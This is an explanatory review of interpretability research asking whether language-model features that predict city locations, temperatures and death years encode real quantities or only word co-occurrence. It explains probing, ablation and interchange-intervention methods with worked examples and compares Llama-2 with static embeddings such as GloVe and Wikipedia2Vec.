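# Do language model features encode quantities or only which words occur together?

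## The question and the tools used to answer it

A language model is a neural network that learns from text alone to predict the next word. Researchers can still read numbers out of its internal workings, such as a city's latitude, the year a person died, or the value of a numeral. They disagree about what this means. The model may encode the number itself, or it may have learned only which words occur together, since the words that appear near a name or numeral often vary with the number.

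Word co-occurrence alone can partly predict a quantity such as a city's temperature, which makes the question hard to answer. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each of about 100 city names by a list of 300 numbers and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the mean annual temperatures of four fifths of the cities. On the remaining fifth, the weighted sum accounted for 47% of the variation in temperature with one collection of lists and 62% with another. Both collections came from programs older and simpler than language models, which learn only from which words appear near each other. The lists for hot cities resembled those for "coconut" and "dengue", while the lists for cold cities resembled those for "skiing" and "polar", and also those for "chemist" and "violinist", which have more to do with European universities and concert halls than with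 the weather.

If the same kind of weighted sum can predict a city's temperature from a language model's internal numbers, the model may have learned how warm cities such as Mumbai are. It may equally have learned only that some cities appear near "snow" and others near "coconut", since those word associations alone could be enough to predict temperature.

### Two accounts of the same reading

Here, a feature is a direction or small subspace in the model's internal numbers that varies with some property of the input. A value is the number that a name, numeral or expression stands for, such as 1.2 metres or the year 1832. Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other in text.

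According to the co-occurrence account, a feature reflects which words appear together, and researchers can read a quantity's value from it only because those words vary with the value. According to the value account, the feature varies with the value itself, whatever words express it. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) defend the value account for numerals.

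For ordinary examples, both accounts predict the same readings, such as cold for Oslo and hot for Mumbai. Their predictions differ only where wording is a poor guide to value. For example, "1.2 metres" and "120 centimetres" are equal lengths but usually appear among different words. The value account predicts the same feature setting for both phrases, while the co-occurrence account predicts settings that differ to the extent that the usual surroundings differ. Similarly, the name of a desert city with a famous indoor ski slope often appears near words about skiing, so the co-occurrence account predicts a reading that is too cold, while the value account predicts a hot one. Barenholtz asks for tests of this kind, using items whose described place or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest.

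A mixture is also possible. Vocabulary might explain how a feature separates cities in warm regions from cities in cold ones, while something else explains its finer distinctions.

### Origin, content and use

People often run together three questions about a feature: where it comes from, what it encodes, and whether the model uses it to calculate.

A model trained only on text must learn its features from that text. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions for birth years and other numeric properties, and they could shift a model's answers by moving its internal numbers along those directions. They still describe all such representations as products of distributional patterns in the training text. That description is compatible with the view that features encode quantities, because a model trained only on text about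 cities might still develop a feature that tracks temperature if the feature helps it predict text.

The question of content is what the feature varies with when wording and value disagree. "Encodes" is ambiguous here. Heinzerling and Inui use "encoded" as shorthand for "easily extracted", and in that sense the static lists encode temperature under both accounts.

Use concerns what the rest of the model does with the feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion, which requires the system to perform its task using the information its activations carry about a property. A readable feature can fail that requirement. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concludes that many features a probe relies on do not drive the model's behaviour.

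A model can use a feature without calculating with it. Calculating means producing an answer from values by a rule that also works for combinations not seen in training. A heuristic is a cue that often predicts the right answer, so a model can rely on it without carrying out the full rule. For example, a model asked which of two cities is warmer could pick the one less associated with the word "snow". It would use a feature and get most pairs right without comparing temperatures.

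### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a fixed table. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them with information from other tokens in the text. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Because the layers add information from the surrounding text, "Paris" has a different activation in a sentence about France than in a sentence about Paris Hilton.

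A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from co-occurrence, and does not process context. It is a useful baseline because whatever researchers read from it must come from co-occurrence. Barenholtz's two collections, GloVe and word2vec, are both static embeddings.

The standard measure of how strongly a word w and a neighbouring word c attract each other is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

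PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / ( #(w) · #(c) ) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of times the two words occur as neighbours, #(w) and #(c) are the number of neighbour pairs containing each, and |D| is the number of pairs in the text. For example, a text might have 1,000,000 pairs, 1,000 of them containing a certain city's name and 2,000 containing "snow". If the two words had no connection, they would occur as neighbours about 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. If they occur as neighbours 16 times, the ratio of actual to expected count is 8, and the PMI is 3 with logarithms to base 2. If a tropical city's name is equally frequent but occurs next to "snow" only once, the ratio is ½ and the PMI is −1.

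One training method for word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. Levy and Goldberg proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that, given enough dimensions, its best solution makes the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector (multiply entry by entry, then add) equal to the two words' PMI minus a constant. With a few hundred dimensions, the dot products only approximate these values, most closely for frequent pairs. GloVe works more directly from the counts, fitting its dot products to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count after an adjustment for each word, as *Linking GloVe with word2vec* (2014) sets out. The word2vec vectors in Barenholtz's experiment came from another word2vec method, continuous bag-of-words. Levy and Goldberg's proof does not cover this method, though it too learns only from words and their neighbours.

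### Linear probes, R² and a toy example

The weighted sum in the opening example is a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property from activations or embeddings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, and still urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

For a vector x the probe's estimate is ŷ = w·x + b, with one weight in w for each entry of x. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which chooses w and b to make this sum as small as possible:

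Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the squared error over the training items. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Barenholtz's probe needs the penalty because it has 300 weights and only about 80 training cities. Without it, countless sets of weights would fit the training cities perfectly, and most would make poor predictions for other cities.

Researchers then score the probe on items it has not seen, usually by R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains:

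R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean has an R² of 0. R² is negative when the prediction is worse than the mean.

An example with five invented cities shows how a probe can recover a value that nobody stored. Each city's vector has a single entry, the number of times "snow" appears near its name.

| City | Count of "snow" | Actual temperature (°C) | Probe's estimate (°C) |
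|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 30 | 9 | 9.4 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 15.0 |
| D | 10 | 19 | 20.6 |
| E | 0 | 27 | 26.2 |

With λ set to zero, the best-fitting probe is temperature = 26.2 − 0.56 × count. Its squared errors add up to 4.4, against 318 for guessing the mean of 15 degrees, so R² is 1 − 4.4/318, or about 0.99. The table of counts contains no temperatures. The experimenter supplied them when fitting the probe, and the fit only determined how to convert snow counts into degrees.

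We can now add two cities where the wording suggests the wrong temperature. City F, the desert city with the ski slope, has a temperature of 28 degrees and a count of 30. City G, a cold, dry mining town that people rarely write about in connection with snow, has a temperature of 2 degrees and a count of 5. The probe predicts 9.4 degrees for F and 23.4 for G, which gives an R² of about −1.4 on these two cities alone. A feature that followed temperature would have placed F among the hot cities and G among the cold ones.

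A probe can also reach a high R² by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label of the same kind as the real ones. Because the labels are unrelated to meaning or grammar, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech labelling, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could therefore have achieved almost all of its accuracy by memorising words, which is one reason linear probes are the common choice.

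For numeric properties, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the values among the items or replace the vectors with random ones. Heinzerling and Inui did both for birth years, and the predictive power disappeared. Wallace, Wang and colleagues also used random vectors as a baseline when they decoded numbers from embeddings in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019). These controls cannot distinguish the value account from the co-occurrence account. The snow counts in the toy table carry information about temperature, so shuffling the temperatures would destroy the fit just as it would if each vector contained the temperature itself.

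### Subspace ablation

To find out which part of a vector carries the information, researchers remove a part and see what is lost. Subspace ablation subtracts from a vector its component along chosen directions:

x′ = x − UUᵀx

The columns of U are the chosen directions. They are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Uᵀx measures how far x extends along each direction, and multiplying the result by U turns those measurements back into a vector that can be subtracted.

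Let u = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction to remove from the vector x = (2, 1). The extent of x along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the component to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no extent along u because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The directions to remove can come from a probe's weights or from words. For example, Barenholtz takes the vectors of 27 climate and weather words, finds the main directions they span, and removes those directions from the city vectors.

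Removing any directions destroys information, whatever they stand for, so the random-subspace control repeats the ablation with random directions for comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) show how much this control matters, using BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. To remove a grammatical property, they fitted a probe, deleted its directions, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For the labels of grammatical relations, this removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so nearly all of the drop came from the number of directions removed. The choice of directions mattered more for broad parts of speech, where removing the 264 directions found by the probes lowered accuracy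 to 62%, while removing 264 random ones lowered it only to 90%.

In two of three comparisons in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), the random removal even did more harm than the targeted one. This no longer happened when more precise removal methods replaced the repeated probing.

A control that removes the same number of directions can still remove much less of the vector. In the worked example, removing u took away four fifths of the squared length of x, whereas removing the direction (0, 1) would have taken away one fifth. Some researchers therefore match the amount of variance removed rather than the number of directions.

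### Stored vectors and running models

Two different experiments are called ablation. In one, the researcher removes part of each stored vector, fits a new probe to what remains, and compares the R² before and after. This tests whether a linear probe can still recover the property. It is the only version available for static embeddings, because they have no later layers and produce no answers.

In the other method, the researcher ablates an activation while the model is running, lets the remaining layers continue from the altered vector, and checks whether the model's answers change. This tests whether the model uses the information in that activation.

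*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example that shows why fitting a new probe after an ablation and measuring the model's answers cannot substitute for each other. Suppose an activation contains the same quantity y twice, h = (y, y), and the original probe happens to rely on the first entry. Ablating that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y without loss from the second entry. The model's answers collapse if the later layers rely on the first entry, but do not change if they rely on the second.

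Jiang found real networks in which the two results diverge. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets are nested, ablating the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe still scored 100%. The opposite occurred in one training run of a network that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51%, near chance, but the network solved the task as well as before. The network may still have encoded the quantity in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

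### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Ablation removes a feature, whereas an interchange intervention changes its value to test whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's.

Suppose the base question is "Which is warmer, Oslo or Rome?" and the source question is "Which is warmer, Mumbai or Rome?". A researcher suspects that a certain part of the activation at the first city carries its temperature. To test this, they run the model on the base question but replace that part of the activation at "Oslo" with the same part from "Mumbai". If the suspicion is right and the model compares temperatures, its answer should change from "Rome" to "Oslo". If it answers "Mumbai", the inserted part also carries the city's identity.

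Even if the expected change occurs, either account could be true, because a part that encoded only the absence of snow-related words around Mumbai could also produce it. Distinguishing the accounts requires a source city like F or G in the toy example, whose temperature is the opposite of what the vocabulary around it suggests.

Finding the right part to swap is still difficult, because a network may spread one quantity over many entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network for the logical "and". Its inputs p and q are each 1 (true) or 0 (false). The network computes two hidden numbers, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

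Suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1, which gives hidden numbers (−0.34, 0.94), and the source has p = 1 and q = 1, which gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ stood for p, copying h₁ from the source into the base would set p to 1, and the answer should become "true". But the hidden numbers then sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false". The hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives p as the first coordinate and q as the second. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotating forward again gives hidden numbers (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true", as predicted.

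Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. It looks for the subspace of activations where a change alters the model's answer in a specified way. The researcher first states a hypothesis about the intermediate quantities, which determines the correct answer after each swap. The search then adjusts the rotation to maximise the share of swaps that produce that answer, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes this procedure. The model's parameters stay frozen throughout, and the final score comes from new pairs of inputs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes.

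A trained search can succeed for the wrong reason. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that swapping a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect runs through a normally dormant pathway.

Even a perfect score may not show what a subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues trained one network to judge whether two pairs of items match in the same way (the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both), and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "mammal" follows from "dog". DAS reached 100% on both. In the sentence network, the subspace that seemed to encode the relation between the two words could be split into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. The subspace in the equality network could not be split this way, because it encoded the relation itself, separately from the items.

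## Reading locations and dates from names

Researchers recovered maps from word statistics long before they probed large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied how the names of 50 large US cities were used in three collections of newspaper articles. They gave each city a vector of 300 numbers using latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph, so that cities with similar contexts get similar vectors. They then placed the cities on a plane, with similar ones close together. For articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, positions along one axis correlated at 0.61 with longitude and positions along the other at 0.32 with latitude. Correlations for the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* were between 0.29 and 0.44.

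The plane was made without coordinates, so nothing fixed which way was north. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) describes this as a limit of such maps, because the text is equally consistent with the real layout and one with north and south reversed. A probe removes this limit because the experimenter supplies the coordinates of the training cities.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, fitted a probe of this kind to word2vec vectors for 1,645 cities. For cities outside the training set, the distances between predicted positions correlated at 0.88 with the real distances. For countries the correlation was only 0.49, and some of the errors reflected cultural rather than geographic closeness. The probe put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near better-known islands such as Mauritius, and moved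 Panama and El Salvador towards South America.

The same probe predicted countries' international calling codes well, but did worse than guessing the mean on the numeric country codes of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Calling codes follow regions (those beginning with 2 are in Africa, for example, and those beginning with 4 in western and northern Europe), while ISO codes run in roughly alphabetical order. The probe could therefore predict calling codes from the region alone, much as counts of "snow" were enough to predict temperature in the toy example.

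Early language models did little better than word vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared word2vec with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities, using linear probes to predict each city's coordinates. Compared with probes trained on shuffled coordinates, the average error was 50% lower for word2vec, 56% lower for the larger version of BERT and 36% lower for GPT-2. Average errors were still 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, roughly small enough to identify the right continent.

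### A map of the world from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested much larger models and reached a different conclusion. They argued that language models learn coherent representations that reflect the real world, rather than only an enormous collection of superficial statistics. They described earlier studies as covering a few hundred well-known cities and finding fairly weak correlations, which is fair to Louwerse and Zwaan but less so to Gupta and colleagues. Their point about model size was stronger. The largest model that Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million parameters, whereas the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark tested have 7 to 70 billion.

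Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names, each name paired with a location or a date. They ran each name through the model, saved every layer's activation at the name's last token, and fitted ridge regression probes to predict the location or date from those activations. The table gives R² on names the probes were not trained on, using activations from a layer 60% of the way through the model.

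| Names | Number | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
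| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer were barely more accurate than linear ones, and asking for the coordinates in the prompt had little effect on accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model, meaning an internal model of the processes behind the text.

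They also described a way in which the conclusion could be wrong. Suppose a model has one feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then give each country's feature a weight equal to the country's average latitude:

predicted latitude = Σ (feature for country c) × (average latitude of c)

This probe would put every French town at the same latitude, near the middle of France, and would still score well. The model would encode only which country each place is in. The geometry would come from the coordinates that the experimenter used to train the probe.

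To test for this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe and then applied it to that country's places. They measured proximity error, which for a given place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out of training. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

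Gurnee and Tegmark called the result for places weak evidence, because features for regions that cross national borders could also produce it. For example, a probe trained without Austrian towns can still estimate their locations from features they share with German and Swiss towns.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the information that can be read from its activations. In Llama-2-7B they found a single neuron (one unit in a layer) whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set this neuron to different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a work appeared changed. Switching off a neuron that tracked location harmed the model's predictions most in passages about climate, such as those giving a tropical town's climate classification. These results are good evidence that the model uses the neurons, but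 they don't settle whether the neurons encode quantities or only which words occur together, since a neuron that tracked tropical vocabulary would also help predict a climate classification.

Later studies extended the finding without settling that question. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) ran the world dataset through many smaller models and found that R² rose steadily with model size, with a visible signal even in tiny models. Errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries whose names occur often in the training text. Both accounts predict this difference, because a model needs text that mentions a place to learn either its location or the words that occur with it.

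Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used vectors that represent whole texts, which companies such as OpenAI and Google provide for search. They took the difference between the average vectors of early and late texts as a time axis and ranked US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 along it. As a control for news articles, they built the axis from texts chosen without regard to date. Like shuffling a probe's target values, this guards against chance patterns, but it cannot rule out that the axis reflects vocabulary, since speeches contain the names and events of their year.

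### The same names in static embeddings

Barenholtz first tested static embeddings on 100 cities and 194 historical figures, which did not allow a direct comparison with Llama-2. The current version of the paper, from October 2026, uses the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released and keeps their training and test split. For names of several words, Barenholtz averages the words' vectors. Barenholtz also extracted new activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, an open model trained on much less text, and came within 0.01 of the published Llama-2 scores.

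These are the R² values on the 6,690 test places and 7,316 test figures that GloVe covers:

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Static embeddings thus account for about half the variance, and the language models for considerably more. Most of the gain arises in the layers, as the model processes the name. Simply combining the pieces of a long name is not enough, since averaging the vectors in Llama-2's fixed token table over all of a name's tokens gives only 0.53 and 0.60. Longer vectors do not explain the gain either, since Llama-2's activations still reach 0.86 and 0.87 on coordinates when compressed to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors.

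### Why entity vectors do better than word vectors

The layers can work out which place or person a name refers to, which an average of word vectors cannot do. Godey and colleagues mention the Swiss town of Fully, whose name is also a common English adverb. GloVe has one vector for both, and it mostly reflects the adverb. For Blanche of Castile, a thirteenth-century queen of France, the average combines the vectors for "blanche", "of" and "castile", and the vector for "blanche" also reflects everyone else with that name.

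Wikipedia2Vec avoids this by giving each Wikipedia article's subject, or entity, a vector of its own. Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, describe training that minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_words + L_links + L_graph

Each loss penalises poor predictions in a version of the skip-gram task. For L_words, the program predicts the neighbours of each word, as in ordinary word2vec. For L_links, it takes each hyperlink to an entity and uses the entity's vector to predict the words around the link. For L_graph, it predicts which other entities have articles linked with a given entity's article. The vector for the town of Fully therefore reflects only text about the town and the articles linked to it, not uses of the adverb "fully". The program ignores tables and the summary boxes at the top of articles, so it does not learn from the coordinates listed there.

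Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On the test items that have one, Barenholtz found the following, with latitude before longitude in the second column:

| Representation | R², coordinates | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
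| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

When each vector represents the right entity, static associations match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and outperform it on year of death. They are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death, but Llama-2-7B is clearly better on coordinates.

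Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R² on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is 1,192 kilometres, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the entity vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can lower it substantially even when many predictions are good. Pythia's predictions are evidently fairly accurate for many locations and very inaccurate for some, while the entity vectors' predictions are moderately wrong for most.

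### The right country, or the right place within it

Barenholtz then asked how much of this accuracy comes from sorting names into the right group. For places, the comparison is an oracle, a predictor that is given each place's true country. It predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country, so Marseille and Lille get the same prediction. The oracle's R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any language model in the comparison.

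For historical figures, predicting the correct century of death is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00. Years spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while the death years of the test figures with entity vectors have a standard deviation of 482 years. Predicting the middle of the correct century would therefore leave about 29²/482², or 0.4%, of the variance unexplained. A probe could even shuffle the death years within each century and still have an R² above 0.99.

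Barenholtz measured ordering within countries by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlating the remainders. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. No representation meaningfully ordered historical figures within centuries, and Llama-2's correlation there was 0.12.

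Within continents, Llama-2's correlation for latitude is 0.80, against 0.33 for GloVe. The country oracle reaches 0.92, so most of Llama-2's ordering could come from information about the country. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country removed all distinctions within countries, yet it raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The same replacement by century raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94.

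Llama-2's activations contain more information about positions within a country than that result suggests. When a probe is trained on the whole world, getting countries right reduces its error much more than getting towns right, so its weights favor differences between countries. When Barenholtz removed country identity from the activations and trained a new probe, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for US places, where differences between countries play no part, had an R² of 0.80 with the same model.

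Still, knowing the state could account for much of the US result, just as knowing the country does for the world result. For New York City, where the names of schools and bus stops give a model little information about their location, R² was only 0.22.

### Leaving out continents and periods

Leaving out one country still leaves its neighbours in the training set. Barenholtz therefore left out whole continents, training the probe on four and testing it on the fifth. With every representation, the probe did worse than simply predicting the mean of the test coordinates. For latitude and longitude, R² was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors.

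The probes' median longitude error for Oceania was between 148 and 181 degrees, depending on the representation. A westward error of that size would place a town in eastern Australia, at 145 degrees east, somewhere between Britain and the middle of the Atlantic. This might well happen if a probe had learned to locate places by their associations with English-speaking countries, although Barenholtz does not test this explanation.

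For dates, the language models had a small advantage. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of deaths and left each period out of training in turn. R² on the omitted periods was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors, which had equalled Llama-2 on a random split. Llama-2 did best when the training data included figures from both before and after the omitted period. Its median error was 97 years for deaths between 1600 and 1814, and 509 years for those before 1151.

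These failures are evidence against the claim that the probes had found a general map or timeline, but they do not prove that the models lack one. If an activation encodes both a place's country and its latitude, ridge regression will generally give weight to both, because both reduce the error on the training places. The weights for European countries are then useless for places in Africa, and may spoil a prediction that would have been accurate using the latitude feature alone.

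### British spellings in the east

Barenholtz also looked for the words that could carry the signal in static embeddings. The analysis measured the similarity between the GloVe vectors of 15,923 frequent words and those of 33,500 places, then correlated each word's similarities with the places' latitude and longitude. It excluded most country names and other obviously geographical terms.

Places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Places further west were closer to words linked to American universities and cities, such as "purdue", "baylor" and "anaheim". Places further south were closer to words including "madagascar", "australians" and "dengue". Places further north were closer to a mixture of academic terms, such as "theorem", and the names of companies and politicians. Barenholtz does not try to interpret the northern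 words.

The strongest correlations were about 0.45. None of the words is a coordinate, but British spelling, for example, separates the Americas from places that use it, most of which lie further east. A weighted sum of many such divisions can approximate a position. The earlier version of the paper found a similar pattern for time, with "ancient" and "mythology" closer to people born early, and "industrial" and "revolution" closer to people born late.

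### A better map or richer associations

Llama-2's finer placement of towns could mean that it has a better map. The comparison in some respects favours Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors. Wikipedia's links identify each entity for Wikipedia2Vec, while a language model must infer from the name alone that Fully is a town. Wikipedia2Vec also learns from links between articles as well as neighbouring words, and it is trained on Wikipedia, the source of the places dataset. Llama-2 had none of this help, yet its median error was less than a third as large.

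But richer associations could have the same effect. Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens, and its layers can combine the words of a name with whatever the model has learned about them. If it associates a village with a river, a county and two nearby towns, a probe could place the village much more accurately than from its country alone. Barenholtz accepts that the results do not separate these possibilities, and presents the entity vectors only as proof that associations can produce most of the accuracy.

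*GPSBench* (2026) tested the link between coordinates and places through the answers of 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When matching coordinates to places, the models got the country right 59 to 97% of the time and the city right 1 to 23% of the time. Small random changes to the coordinates made relatively little difference, and *GPSBench* infers that the models have real geographical knowledge and have not merely memorised strings of digits. The result is reasonable evidence against memorised exact strings, but weaker evidence against looser associations, because a small change often leaves the first digits of a coordinate intact, and those may be enough to suggest a country.

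*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another argument for a map. It compares models trained with coordinates written next to descriptions of places and models trained with the location in a latent form. The paper argues that if geographical knowledge were only co-occurrence, the written coordinates should have made location easiest to read from the activations. The latent form did about as well and often better. However, both kinds of training supplied the location explicitly, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

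A high R² on new names shows that a linear probe can recover approximate locations and dates from the activations, and the gap between Llama-2 and the static embeddings shows that the model's layers add something. But a high R² is not enough to conclude that the model represents latitude or time as such, because entity vectors reach about 0.8 on both tasks from associations and links. A higher score from a larger model wouldn't settle the question either, since most places in the test set have associations that agree with their location.

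## Removing directions from a representation

Barenholtz used subspace ablation to find out which word associations a probe relies on when it reads a location or a temperature.

### Projecting out a category of words

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, applies subspace ablation to the static vectors of the 100 cities. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a category of words, such as country names or climate words, and collect their static vectors.
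2. Find the principal components of these vectors, which are the directions along which they differ most. Keep enough of them to cover 90% of the variance, but no more than 20.
3. Project those directions out of every city's vector.
4. Fit a new probe to the altered vectors of the training cities and score it on the test cities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 100 random subspaces for comparison.

Removing the country-name directions lowered R² for latitude by 0.41. Removing the climate directions lowered R² for temperature from 0.47 to −0.17. R² for longitude hardly changed, except when the country-name directions were removed. This pattern fits the co-occurrence account. Climate words separate hot cities from cold ones but provide little information about longitude, because climate depends much more on latitude than on longitude.

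These results are fragile, however, because training used 80 cities and left only about 20 for testing. A single estimate that is off by two standard deviations of the target lowers R² by about 4/20, or 0.2, so two or three such errors could produce a drop as large as the one reported for latitude. The R² of −0.17 for temperature means only that the new probe did worse than guessing the mean, which can easily happen when a probe has many weights, few cities and little signal left.

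The probes themselves may also have been faulty. Before any ablation, their R² for GDP and population was strongly negative. In 2015, Gupta and colleagues had recovered both quantities for countries from word2vec vectors. They measured how far each prediction was from its correct place in a ranked list of all countries. For GDP per capita, the typical error was 11% of the length of the list, compared with 27% for always guessing the mean. For population, it was 25%, compared with 42%. The two results do not strictly conflict, because Gupta and colleagues used longer vectors and studied countries rather than cities, but the probes' total failure is surprising.

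The October version leaves out the city analysis, including temperature. It adds that all its results come from probes fitted with an intercept, the constant b in the probe's formula. If the March probes had no intercept, they would have done worst on targets whose mean is large compared with their spread, such as the logarithm of population. That would explain the failure, though Barenholtz does not connect the failure to the intercept.

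### The same ablation on 33,500 places

In the October version, Barenholtz repeats the ablation with GloVe vectors on the places that Gurnee and Tegmark released. The control is better because it uses 200 sets of random words, matched to the category in number, frequency, capitalisation and vector length, instead of random directions.

Changing the control matters because word vectors are not spread evenly through the space. Twenty random directions in a 300-dimensional space contain on average 20/300, or about 7%, of a vector's squared length. The 20 country-name directions contained 17% of the variance of the place vectors. With random directions as the control, almost any set of real words might seem to carry special information about location.

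The table gives the drop in R² from starting values of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude:

| Category removed | Latitude | Matched random words | Longitude | Matched random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 0.055 |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Cultural and language words | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
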